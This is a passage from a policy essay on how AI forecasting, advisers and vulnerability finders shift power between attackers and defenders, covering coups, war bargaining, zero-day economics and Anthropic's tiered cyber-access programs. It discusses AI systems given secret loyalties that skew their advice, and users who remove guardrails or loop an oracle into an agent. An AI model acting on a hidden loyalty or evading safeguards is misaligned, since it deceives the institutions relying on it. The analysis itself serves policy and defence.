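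*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained to forecast which research ideas will succeed match or beat the largest general models at this task. It proposes using the small models to reward AI agents for good ideas but does not measure how much that would improve the agents' research.

Wang, Liu and colleagues, a team from Amazon and several universities, have since come closer to such a measurement. For *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), they collected records of 2,653 real experiments, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. A language model read a description of the experimental set-up and a proposed change, and predicted how much the change would help. The team compared the predicted ranking of changes with the true one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and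 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the model could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In a separate comparison, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

Wang and colleagues then let a research agent run up to 24 experiments to improve a small language model. Records from the same setting raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. These figures don't measure how much faster AI progress would be, because the model had only about 100 million parameters and gains from such small experiments may not carry over to a large training run. Still, the records helped the agent improve a language model, and Wang and colleagues themselves connect the work to AI systems that improve AI.

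Experimental records mattered more than the choice of model. Among 13 models, the weakest with records (0.638) ranked the changes better than the strongest without them (0.621). AI companies have many such records, while a team building a forecasting tool for diplomats has none. A good geopolitical forecasting tool therefore probably adds little to this kind of spillover. A project that collects research records, or trains models to judge research proposals, could add much more, even if it is meant for safety research.

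Predicting experiments can also save safety researchers time, and alignment was one of the five topics in Wen and colleagues' comparison with experts. Forecasting can already make AI research more efficient, but forecasts of AI progress as a whole have been much less successful and have not yet given governments reliable warning. Alexander recalls that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. It has since solved one. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most.

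### Helping an aggressor choose a moment

The idea that forecasting systems help aggressors is still conjecture. Whether they do depends on what questions an aggressor would want to ask and whether the systems can answer them.

An early-warning forecast, such as the probability that one country will invade another by June, has limited value for the invader, who already knows the plan. But it could show the invader how obvious the preparations have become. The invading government could run the same system its victim uses and change its behaviour until the probability fell. This would help the invader only if it had access to the system and the victim relied on it too heavily.

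An aggressor mostly needs to know what would happen if it attacked, such as whether the victim's allies would fight and how long sanctions would last. These are conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought that the systems were still behind top superforecasters in November 2026 but would improve gradually.

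Even a good conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing an action. Suppose a government has attacked its neighbours ten times and their allies stayed out eight times. If it always attacked when those allies were busy elsewhere, the 80% rate is weak evidence about an attack at another time. The government needs a *causal* forecast, which changes only the attack and keeps everything else the same. An AI system could approximate one by forecasting many combinations of circumstances separately. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. The institute is studying the problem with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

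Defenders also need conditional forecasts, for example to choose between sanctions and talks, so better conditional forecasting would directly help both sides. Better early warning would mostly help defenders, who don't know the aggressor's plan. A funder worried about aggressors therefore has a reason to put early warning first, though this would leave governments with less help in deciding how to respond.

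### Forecasting as training for general reasoning

Forecasting could also speed up AI development if forecasting questions were used to train models. Developers can always write new questions about future events that will have definite answers, and Epoch AI points out that a model cannot have learned outcomes that nobody knows yet. Developers already train models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasting questions would extend this training to politics, economics and war, where a model has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence. A model that learned to do this well might also reason better about other subjects.

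There is little evidence so far that training a model to forecast makes it more capable in general. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on questions drawn from news articles. Its forecasts improved, and so did its calibration on unrelated benchmarks. (A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.) Better calibration is useful, but a model can gain it without becoming able to solve harder problems.

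A result from Wen and colleagues suggests that the spillover may be narrow. Training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of research ideas raised its forecasting accuracy from 51.4% to 77.0%. Training it on its own written reasoning about those ideas, keeping only reasoning that had reached the right answer, left its accuracy at about 48%. At least in this case, the model became much better at forecasting without learning to reason better in writing. General reasoning is also already a commercial priority, so forecasting tools built for existential security would probably account for only a small part of any improvement in it.

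### How good advice helps bad aims

Forethought suggests collecting examples of past errors to train AI advisers that help people avoid big mistakes. To prevent an error, an adviser has to list the options, predict how other people will react and find the step most likely to go wrong, which is the same help a user needs when planning something terrible.

Military coups leave much room for better planning. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome often depends on what officers expect. Few want to fight their colleagues, so each tries to join the side they expect the others to join. An AI adviser would address the plotters' main problem if it could predict which units would hesitate and which message would convince them that the outcome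 was already settled. It could also help a loyal commander decide what to broadcast first.

Experiments give some idea of how much AI could add to persuasion. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes short online debates among 900 people, some of whom unknowingly faced GPT-4. When the model had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where the two were not equally persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people talked with 19 models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Personal details mattered much less than in the GPT-4 debates. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make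 them less accurate.

The participants in both studies had agreed to a conversation, whereas a citizen can ignore a propagandist's chatbot. The studies also measured changes in opinion, which may not affect how someone votes, let alone lead an officer to defect. They are therefore good evidence that AI can help a user persuade people, but weak evidence of how much power that brings.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports a trial that gave small-business owners in Kenya an adviser based on GPT-4, to test whether people gain from AI's strategic advice. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Current models are far better than GPT-4, so the averages may no longer hold. But if advice still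 helps competent people most, a capable conspirator would gain more from it than an amateur.

### Tools for small groups

Forethought warns that some coordination tools could empower small cliques, which makes sense given how the tools would work. For negotiation, Forethought imagines systems that could process each party's private information in complete confidence. Two companies could then learn whether a deal was possible without showing each other their accounts. Conspirators also take a risk when they reveal their plans, because anyone they approach might report them. A tool that revealed people's willingness to cooperate only when it was mutual would make recruiting much safer for them. The confidentiality that makes the tool valuable for honest negotiation would also hide the conspiracy from everyone else.

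*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, considers what small groups could do with much more capable AI. Its central argument is that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI that can do their work would remove that check. The report identifies three risk factors:

- AI systems that replace human staff could be loyal to a single leader instead of to the law;
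- someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then use and trust;
- a few people could have exclusive access to systems that excel at planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

Exclusive access is the factor most relevant to AI advisers. A head of government with the only first-rate AI adviser could plan against courts and rivals who had nothing comparable. An adviser shared by many institutions could be just as dangerous if it had a secret loyalty, because it could skew its advice to each of them slightly in the same direction.

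The report relies on scenarios and the history of coups, so it gives little sense of how likely any of this is. It is more convincing about AI that replaces soldiers and officials than about AI that only advises, because a plotter with brilliant advice still needs people to carry it out. It recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, which could conflict with vetting, since vetting gives the best tools to a chosen few.

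### Whether shared foresight prevents conflict

Supporters of these tools can answer that better foresight mainly helps people who want to avoid a fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Forethought hopes that trusted forecasting systems will "align expectations between parties", which should make that settlement easier to find.

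The political scientist James Fearon set out the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose that countries A and B dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, and that war would do damage worth 10 to each side. If A would win with probability *p*, fighting is worth 100*p* − 10 to A, so A will refuse any settlement that gives it less. By the same reasoning, B will concede at most 100*p* + 10. They fail to find a deal only if A's estimate of *p* is more than 20 percentage points above B's. If both sides believe the same forecast, they use the same *p*, and there is always a range of 20 in which they can agree.

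The results are mixed when only one side has a forecasting system. In the table, A has an accurate system and B has none. B thinks A has a 50% chance of winning and will therefore concede at most 60.

| A's true chance of winning | A's minimum | B's maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 65 | 60 | No deal, unless A can convince B |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | A deal is possible |
| 35% | 25 | 60 | A deal is possible, but B may give up too much |

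The tool prevents a war if its owner was overconfident. If A had believed it had a 75% chance of winning when the truth was 50%, the forecast would lower the minimum it would accept from 65 to 40 and make peace possible. But an owner that learns it is stronger than its rival thinks has a reason to fight, and one that learns it is weaker can bluff. In the bottom row, B might concede 60, but it would have conceded at most 45 if it had known the truth.

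So for tools that only one side has, the counterargument holds mainly when the owner was too confident or can prove that it is reporting its forecast honestly. This is hard to prove because A would announce a high chance of victory whether or not the system had given one. A system with a public record, run by someone both sides trust, would be more persuasive, and Forethought makes its own claim conditional on trust.

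Sharing forecasts does not always help either. If both countries learn that B will be much stronger in five years, A may prefer to fight now because B cannot credibly promise to hold back later. The range of possible agreements would also shrink if a forecasting system identified a moment when A could win with small losses, even if B saw the same forecast.

Another of Harford's concerns is what people lose when they no longer do the forecasting themselves. Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, and officials who receive a number from a machine miss that experience. Harford also warns that people often make predictions to shape the future. Singh's account of coups shows how this could happen, since officers could decide to join a coup because a trusted forecast predicts success, or stay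 in barracks because it predicts failure.

### An adviser without goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an adviser that would avoid some of these dangers. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it on a fixed objective without feedback from real-world events, so it would have no incentive to make its predictions come true.

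The design also addresses self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues observe that several different predictions might each come true if the AI made them public, so it could choose the future by choosing its answer. They suggest asking the system what would happen in a world where it does not exist or has no influence. That suits early warning well, because a government wants to know what will happen if nobody acts on the warning. They would also add a second copy of the system to withhold predictions that could, for example, improperly influence an election.

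Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these measures, which concern the adviser's own aims and influence, would not stop a user with bad aims. A user could ask the system how to build a dangerous weapon, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next, doing it and reporting the result. Forecasting companies already run language models inside software that manages many steps of research, so building such a loop would probably not be the main difficulty.

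An adviser without goals could be more useful to a plotter than an ordinary chatbot, because it would not flatter its user and would give honest odds that the plan would fail. The proposal also has some capability spillover, because Bengio and colleagues want the system to help design scientific experiments and, eventually, to help people build superintelligent AI more safely. Those uses require predicting what an experiment will show before anyone runs it, which is the skill that Wang and colleagues measured.

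Bengio and colleagues rely on technical guardrails, security around the system, and law to prevent misuse. Their guardrail would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and block it above a set threshold, with a stricter threshold when the estimate is uncertain. This could work well for a request to design a weapon, but it is harder to apply to political advice, because a journalist, a loyal officer and a plotter might all ask which generals would obey an unlawful order. A president who controls the system could also remove the guardrail.

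## The argument that defence wins in the long run

The usual reply to worries about vulnerability finders is that the trouble is temporary. AI may help attackers for a few years, but defenders will win once it has found everything there is to find. The argument has five premises:

1. A piece of software contains a finite number of flaws.
2. AI can find nearly all of them.
3. Defenders search before attackers do.
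4. Fixes reach the people who use the software.
5. New code does not add flaws faster than defenders remove them.

All five have to hold, at least roughly. Flaws are probably finite, but fixes already reach many organisations too late.

### Why more searching helps attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into a conflict. In their model, a program has *N* flaws and each side finds some of them at random. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of zero-days is

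*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once both search a lot, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds, so further searching leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

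Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small army leaves gaps in a long border, and an attacker can mass its troops at one of them, but a large enough army can cover the whole border. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited that gap when it invaded in 1940. They think it plausible that the defenders would have done notably better if both sides had twice the resources.

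A simplified example shows how far the searching has to go. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The attacker alone finds a given flaw with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance that the attacker has at least one zero-day is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's zero-days, on average | Chance of at least one |
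|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

If both sides improve from finding 10% of the flaws to finding 90%, the attacker is no worse off than before. Defenders have a better than even chance of leaving no zero-day only when that share passes about 99.3%, so finding "nearly all" of the flaws is a demanding standard.

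The example overstates the risk to well-protected software, where one flaw is often not enough for a successful attack. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four zero-days in Windows. At *p* = 99%, the chance that the attacker has four or more flaws is only about 2%. Layers of protection let defenders benefit from better searching well before they have found every flaw.

### If both sides find the same flaws

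The example also assumes that the two sides search independently, which becomes less likely if they use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the flaws found by automated tools might overlap more than those found by people, and they showed that such overlap favours the defender. If both sides ran the same model in the same way and found the same 50 flaws, the defender could fix all 50, and the attacker would have no zero-days even though 50 other flaws remained.

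Partial overlap reduces the attacker's average number of zero-days more than it reduces the chance of having at least one. Suppose both sides get the same result on 90% of the flaws and search independently for the rest. At *p* = 50%, the attacker's average falls from 25 zero-days to 2.5, but the chance of having at least one is still 92%. With 99% overlap, that chance is 22%.

Attackers can also reduce the overlap on purpose. They already concentrate on code that defenders' automated tests do not reach, and they could switch to a different model or apply far more computing power to one neglected component. Similar models help defenders most when repair is fast, because overlap works against defenders while a repair is in progress. Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines for this reason.

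Before AI models could find software flaws, the overlap between the flaws that different parties found was low. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that more than one party had found 12.7% of the flaws in its data. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android, and in both cases more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. The research organisation RAND had estimated that only about 6% of flaws are rediscovered within a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). RAND had studied more than 200 zero-days, which were publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery (Defense Daily, *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*).

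If searches were independent, the rediscovery rate would be a rough estimate of *p*. A rate of 6–13% would put 2017 software near the top of the table, where more searching by both sides gives attackers more zero-days.

*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), a set of slides for a Black Hat conference talk, gives two possible explanations for a low collision rate. Flaws may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case fixing one flaw gives only modest protection. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few people find any. The second explanation favours the finite-flaws argument more, because AI can make hard searches easy but would still have to work through a plentiful supply of flaws.

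### Whether flaws run out

Every program of fixed size has a finite number of flaws, but the number could be so large that years of searching hardly reduce it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla examined public records of 1,391 flaws, and four operating systems including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, to see whether the rate of discovery fell over time. The data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate.

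Rescorla concluded that finding flaws might do no measurable good. Announcing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users are slow to install fixes. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless somebody else finds the same flaw. Announcing it therefore reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

(chance of rediscovery) × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > (cost of public attacks).

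If secret attacks do half as much damage as the public ones that follow, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed 1/1.5, or 67%, for finding and fixing flaws to be worthwhile. The 2017 estimates are far below that, although they cover shorter periods than the whole life of a program. AI is raising the chance of rediscovery, so Rescorla's test now supports finding and fixing flaws more strongly than it did in 2005.

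*Milk or Wine* (2006), by Ozment and Schechter, gave better evidence that flaws run out. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and read old versions of the code to find out when each flaw had entered it. People reported 140 flaws over the seven and a half years studied, and 87 of these were already in the code at the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

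The decline was slow. The median original flaw lasted at least 2.6 years, and by the end people had found about 68% of the original flaws, according to a statistical model. An attacker who had independently found the same share would have had about 22 zero-days for every 100 original flaws. In a note later added to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment said that the decline starts later and is slower than the paper had predicted.

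Ozment and Schechter also had no record of how hard people were looking for flaws, and fewer reports can mean fewer flaws or less interest. The encryption library OpenSSL had few known flaws until a serious one, Heartbleed, became public in 2014 and drew attention to the project. By the end of 2016, its developers had found and fixed 91 flaws.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the browser Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with age. This supports the idea that searching for vulnerabilities has a lasting effect, at least in well-maintained software.

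How soon the supply runs out also depends on who is searching. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the number of flaws found per week as

*C* × *t*^(−α),

where *t* is the number of weeks of searching, *C* is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. Simple fuzzers, which feed a program altered inputs until it crashes, have an α between 2 and 4. They find many flaws at first and almost none after a few months. People who take part in reward programmes have an α of about 0.4 as a group. With Lohn and Jackson's figures, they would find about 100 flaws in a program in the first year and more than 300 in the next nine.

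When α is below 1, the formula implies an endless supply of flaws. Lohn and Jackson recognise that a real program would eventually run out, but this could take many years. They warn that more creative search tools could be counterproductive because they would keep finding flaws for defenders to manage and attackers to exploit. Language models read and reason about code, so they probably search more like people than like fuzzers. But they are also much faster than people, and at a hundred times the speed, ten years of human searching would take about five weeks.

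### Mozilla's evidence

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides the best-known case for optimism. Firefox 148 included fixes for 22 security flaws found with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

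The numbers alone do not show this. The second model found about twelve times as many flaws as the first, so the first had left most of them behind, and a third model might do the same to the second. (The total also says little about how many flaws an attacker could have used. A reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog counted only three flaws credited to Claude in the public notes for Firefox 150, so many of the 271 may have been minor or grouped together.)

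Mozilla's better evidence is that its engineers have seen no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview cannot, and none found by the model that an elite human researcher could not have found. If AI were exposing flaws beyond human reach, some of the 271 should have looked strange to experts. Mozilla adds that attackers benefit from any gap between what machines and people can find, because they can put months of expert work into finding a single flaw. They would lose that advantage if machines could find everything that experts can.

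A more direct way to test whether the supply of flaws is running out would be to have a new model search the old version of Firefox without being told about the 271 flaws. Suppose it found 250 flaws, of which 240 were among the 271. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 271 × 250 / 240, or 282, and few would remain. If only 50 of the 250 were among the 271, the total would be about 1,355. But two similar models would miss the same flaws, which could make the estimate much too low, so a fair test would need a very different kind of searcher.

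### Whether searching first is enough

Defenders have a head start. A company can search its own source code, which outsiders often cannot see, and some AI developers give defenders early access to their strongest models. Most usefully, a company can search its code before releasing it. Google used AI to find another flaw in SQLite before the faulty code was released, so no user needed a patch. Lohn and Jackson observe that speed is more useful than creativity here, since the aim is to remove as many flaws as possible before attackers see the program.

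But defenders need to find every flaw as well as start first. Suppose they find 99 of a program's 100 flaws, and attackers then have a 50% chance of finding the last one. If a company runs 20 such programs, attackers will almost certainly find a flaw in at least one of them (the probability is 1 − 0.5²⁰). Old software may have no defenders searching it if its maker has closed down or moved on to other products.

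### When programmers keep adding flaws

Software that people use rarely stays the same, so defenders have to search new code as well as old. In *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, Faghani (2026) models the change in the number of undiscovered flaws as

(new flaws) − (flaws found) − (flaws removed in other ways, such as by retiring old code).

If programmers add no new flaws to a product, searchers eventually find all the existing ones. Otherwise, the number of undiscovered flaws settles at the level where discoveries equal additions. Suppose programmers add 10 flaws each month and searchers find 5% of the undiscovered ones. The number settles at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If AI raises the share found each month to 20%, the number falls to 50, which is a large and permanent gain for defenders but still leaves some flaws undiscovered.

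The change also produces a difficult transition. In the first month, searchers find 20% of the 200 flaws, or 40. Maintainers who can repair 15 a month fall behind for eight or nine months, when about 80 known flaws are waiting, and they need about two and a half years to clear the backlog. Maintainers who can repair only nine a month never clear it. So in the long run, the number of flaws that maintainers must repair depends on how many flaws programmers add, however fast the search is.

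AI could raise or lower the number of flaws in software. It can review each change before release, which should mean fewer flaws per line, but it also lets people write far more lines. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) takes no position on which effect is larger. Experience alone had not solved the problem before AI assistants became common, since Shi and colleagues found that newer developers' code was not necessarily more secure.

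Mozilla attaches a similar caveat to its optimism. Firefox is complex, but its designers divided it into parts that people can understand. If AI writes more of the code and programs become too complex for people to follow, flaws could become harder to find at least as fast as search tools improve. Mozilla therefore wants browsers and operating systems to stay understandable. A company under pressure to release features quickly may not make the same choice.

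### When fixes do not reach users

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla, provided defenders can patch flaws and deliver the patches to users quickly. Firefox meets that condition better than most software because it has a full-time security team and regular releases. By November, open-source maintainers had released fixes for only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

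If both sides find all 100 flaws in the program from the earlier example, defenders write 100 patches and attackers have no zero-days left. But if users install only 90% of the patches, a typical machine still has ten open flaws, and attackers can study the patches to learn where the remaining flaws are.

In practice, installation is uneven. If nine machines in ten received every patch and the tenth received none, the average would still be ten open flaws per machine, but the unpatched machine would have all 100. The long-run argument could then be right only for owners who install patches.

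Lohn and Jackson calculate how many machines are exposed over time after a flaw becomes public. A machine is exposed if its owner has not installed a patch and somebody has built an exploit. Using data from before AI could build exploits, they find that exposure peaks at 41% of machines after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. (These figures cover the minority of flaws that become public before a patch exists.)

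When the speed of each step is varied, writing patches instantly helps only a little, because most of the delay comes afterwards. Building exploits instantly makes things much worse. Installing patches faster helps most. At the baseline rate, owners take about 100 days to install half of the patches, so 68% of machines are still unpatched 55 days after a patch comes out. If installation were five times as fast, only 15% would be. A funder who wants to help defenders should therefore prioritise safe, automatic updating over tools that write patches.

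Faster updating is difficult partly because updates can do damage. Nearly 5% of security fixes in open-source projects harm the software in some way, and 7% fail to fix the vulnerability completely. An organisation that has to keep a hospital or factory running has good reason to test a patch before installing it.

Murphy and Stone call organisations that are chronically late "trailing-edge". They rely on old software, have few security staff and struggle to adopt even standard practices. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Being late may have been a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were scarce, but cheap AI attacks make it more dangerous even if an organisation's defences stay the same.

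Two attacks in 2017 caused heavy damage even though patches were already available. WannaCry encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, about two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used. The credit agency Equifax heard about a critical flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May, stole records on about 148 million Americans, and went unnoticed for 76 days. Equifax had not followed advice from an audit years earlier to keep an accurate list of its systems and automate its patching.

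AI could have helped Equifax, since a tool that continuously catalogues a company's software might have found the forgotten application. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge organisations to gain from safer products and cheaper code review too. But someone has to adapt such a tool to each company's mix of systems, and companies tend to raise their security budgets only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will also compete for scarce specialists.

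Some owners of vulnerable systems cannot install a fix even if they want to. OpenSSL's fix for Heartbleed was simple, but owners of industrial controllers and network equipment had to wait for each manufacturer to build and test an update. That took weeks, and owners whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got one.

Even if AI speeds up both sides equally, defenders may lose ground. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, 2026) models attackers who gather around a flaw while it waits for a patch. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than defenders effectively patch them. Speeding up attack and defence in the same proportion can move the defenders' bottleneck between finding and patching, and let the expected number of attacks grow without limit. This is a result about a model, and real attackers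 lose interest or run out of targets, but it undermines the assumption that equal progress favours neither side.

### Exploits and live intrusions

The finite-flaws argument is about finding flaws, and getting better at that probably favours defenders in the long run. Building exploits mostly helps attackers, although defenders can use exploits to check and rank flaws. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency added around 240 flaws to its list of those that attackers are known to have used, while about 4,000 new flaws were rated critical. Attackers probably would have exploited more flaws if they had had time to build the exploits, and AI is removing that limit.

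Exploit-building should become less useful once flaws are rare and most machines are up to date. The dangerous period is therefore the transition, which probably includes 2026 and 2027. Attackers can study each patch for released software, and AI lets them use what they learn faster than many owners can update. Searching for flaws before release avoids this problem, but it doesn't protect the code that people already run.

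A live intrusion is different again, because the attacker has to navigate a particular company's network and can often start with a stolen password or a deceived employee. Removing every software flaw would make intrusions harder but would not stop them. Defenders have advantages here too, since they control the network and can watch all of it. Murphy and Stone expect them eventually to be decisively better at noticing intruders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and found that AI has no single effect on the balance.

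### Biology, persuasion and AI research

Supporters of defensive AI sometimes extend the long-run argument beyond software. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- a defender who fully covers a point defeats an attack there;
- with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point;
- at lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps;
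- the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence has been offered as a counterexample to the argument that defence wins in the long run. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. If both sides fire a hundred times as many, a hundred times as many get through. The defender would win in the long run only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. More investment on both sides therefore keeps helping the attacker.

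Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. By their conditions, biology looks worse for defenders than software. A vaccine is the nearest thing to a patch, but manufacturers have to make it in bulk, people have to accept it, and it can't reach a billion people overnight. There are also too many possible diseases to prepare a vaccine for each. Defenders do better with protection that works without knowing the threat in advance, such as the air filters that Buterin favours. If clean air could stop most airborne infections, defenders could come closer to covering every point of attack without first identifying every pathogen. So the long-run argument might hold for this kind of general protection, but it gives little support to AI that finds biological dangers one at a time.

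Vulnerability to persuasion can't be patched either. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people with fraudulent messages, is the best-studied case. Training and experience have reduced the share of people who click from about 25% to about 3%. But if an attacker sends 100 messages and each has a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Organisations also hire new people who lack that training and experience, much as programmers add new code.

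Detection offers defenders more hope, because every message gives somebody a chance to report the attack. In Lohn and Jackson's model, an attacker has at best a 28% chance of tricking somebody before anyone reports the campaign. With AI that writes as convincingly as a person who has studied the victim, the chance rises to 84%. If automatic filters then catch a quarter of the messages, it falls back to 28%, but further improvements in AI writing could raise it again. Political persuasion is even harder to defend against, because a filter can't treat a message as an attack just because it is persuasive.

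The comparison with software fails almost completely in AI research. Finding a way to make models more honest does not stop somebody else from discovering a capability. A fix may also stop working when developers train a new model, so safety researchers have no fixed list of failures to work through. Automated safety research therefore cannot rely on defence winning in the long run, especially if the first serious failure could leave nobody to repair it.

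## Selective access that puts defenders first

If AI tools help attackers most during the transition, defenders need time with the best tools before attackers get anything similar. Selective access is meant to provide that time by giving vetted defenders the tools first. *Asymmetry by Design*, a May 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this approach differential access and proposes three levels of it, each matched to how dangerous a tool's abilities are.

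| Level | Risk it suits | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower | Opens the tool to everyone and encourages important defenders to adopt it |
| Manage access | Medium | Controls distribution and gives certain defenders priority |
| Deny by default | Higher | Restricts the tool to a few selected defenders |

Some defenders get the tool even at the strictest level, because adversaries will eventually have something like it. IAPS also wants developers to consider each defender's role and how mature its security is.

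Biosecurity researchers proposed an earlier form of the idea in 2023, in which developers of AI tools for biological design would authenticate users before letting them use the riskiest tools. Authentication is easier in biology in one respect, because most people who need such tools work at institutions that can vouch for them. But much of the world's software depends on volunteers who don't do that work for an employer.

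### Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is close to the deny-by-default end of the spectrum. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could scan their own code and open-source code, and test their own systems with simulated attacks. Once their free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output.

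On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

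In October Anthropic opened its strongest models to far more people. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the current terms.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking and ranking flaws | No default limit |
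| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

Every tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, but the tiers differ in which requests the model refuses. Approval covers an organisation's work on its own systems, and a firm needs separate permission to serve customers. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter. It sets no target for the Specialized tier, where it reviews every applicant with the US government.

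### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

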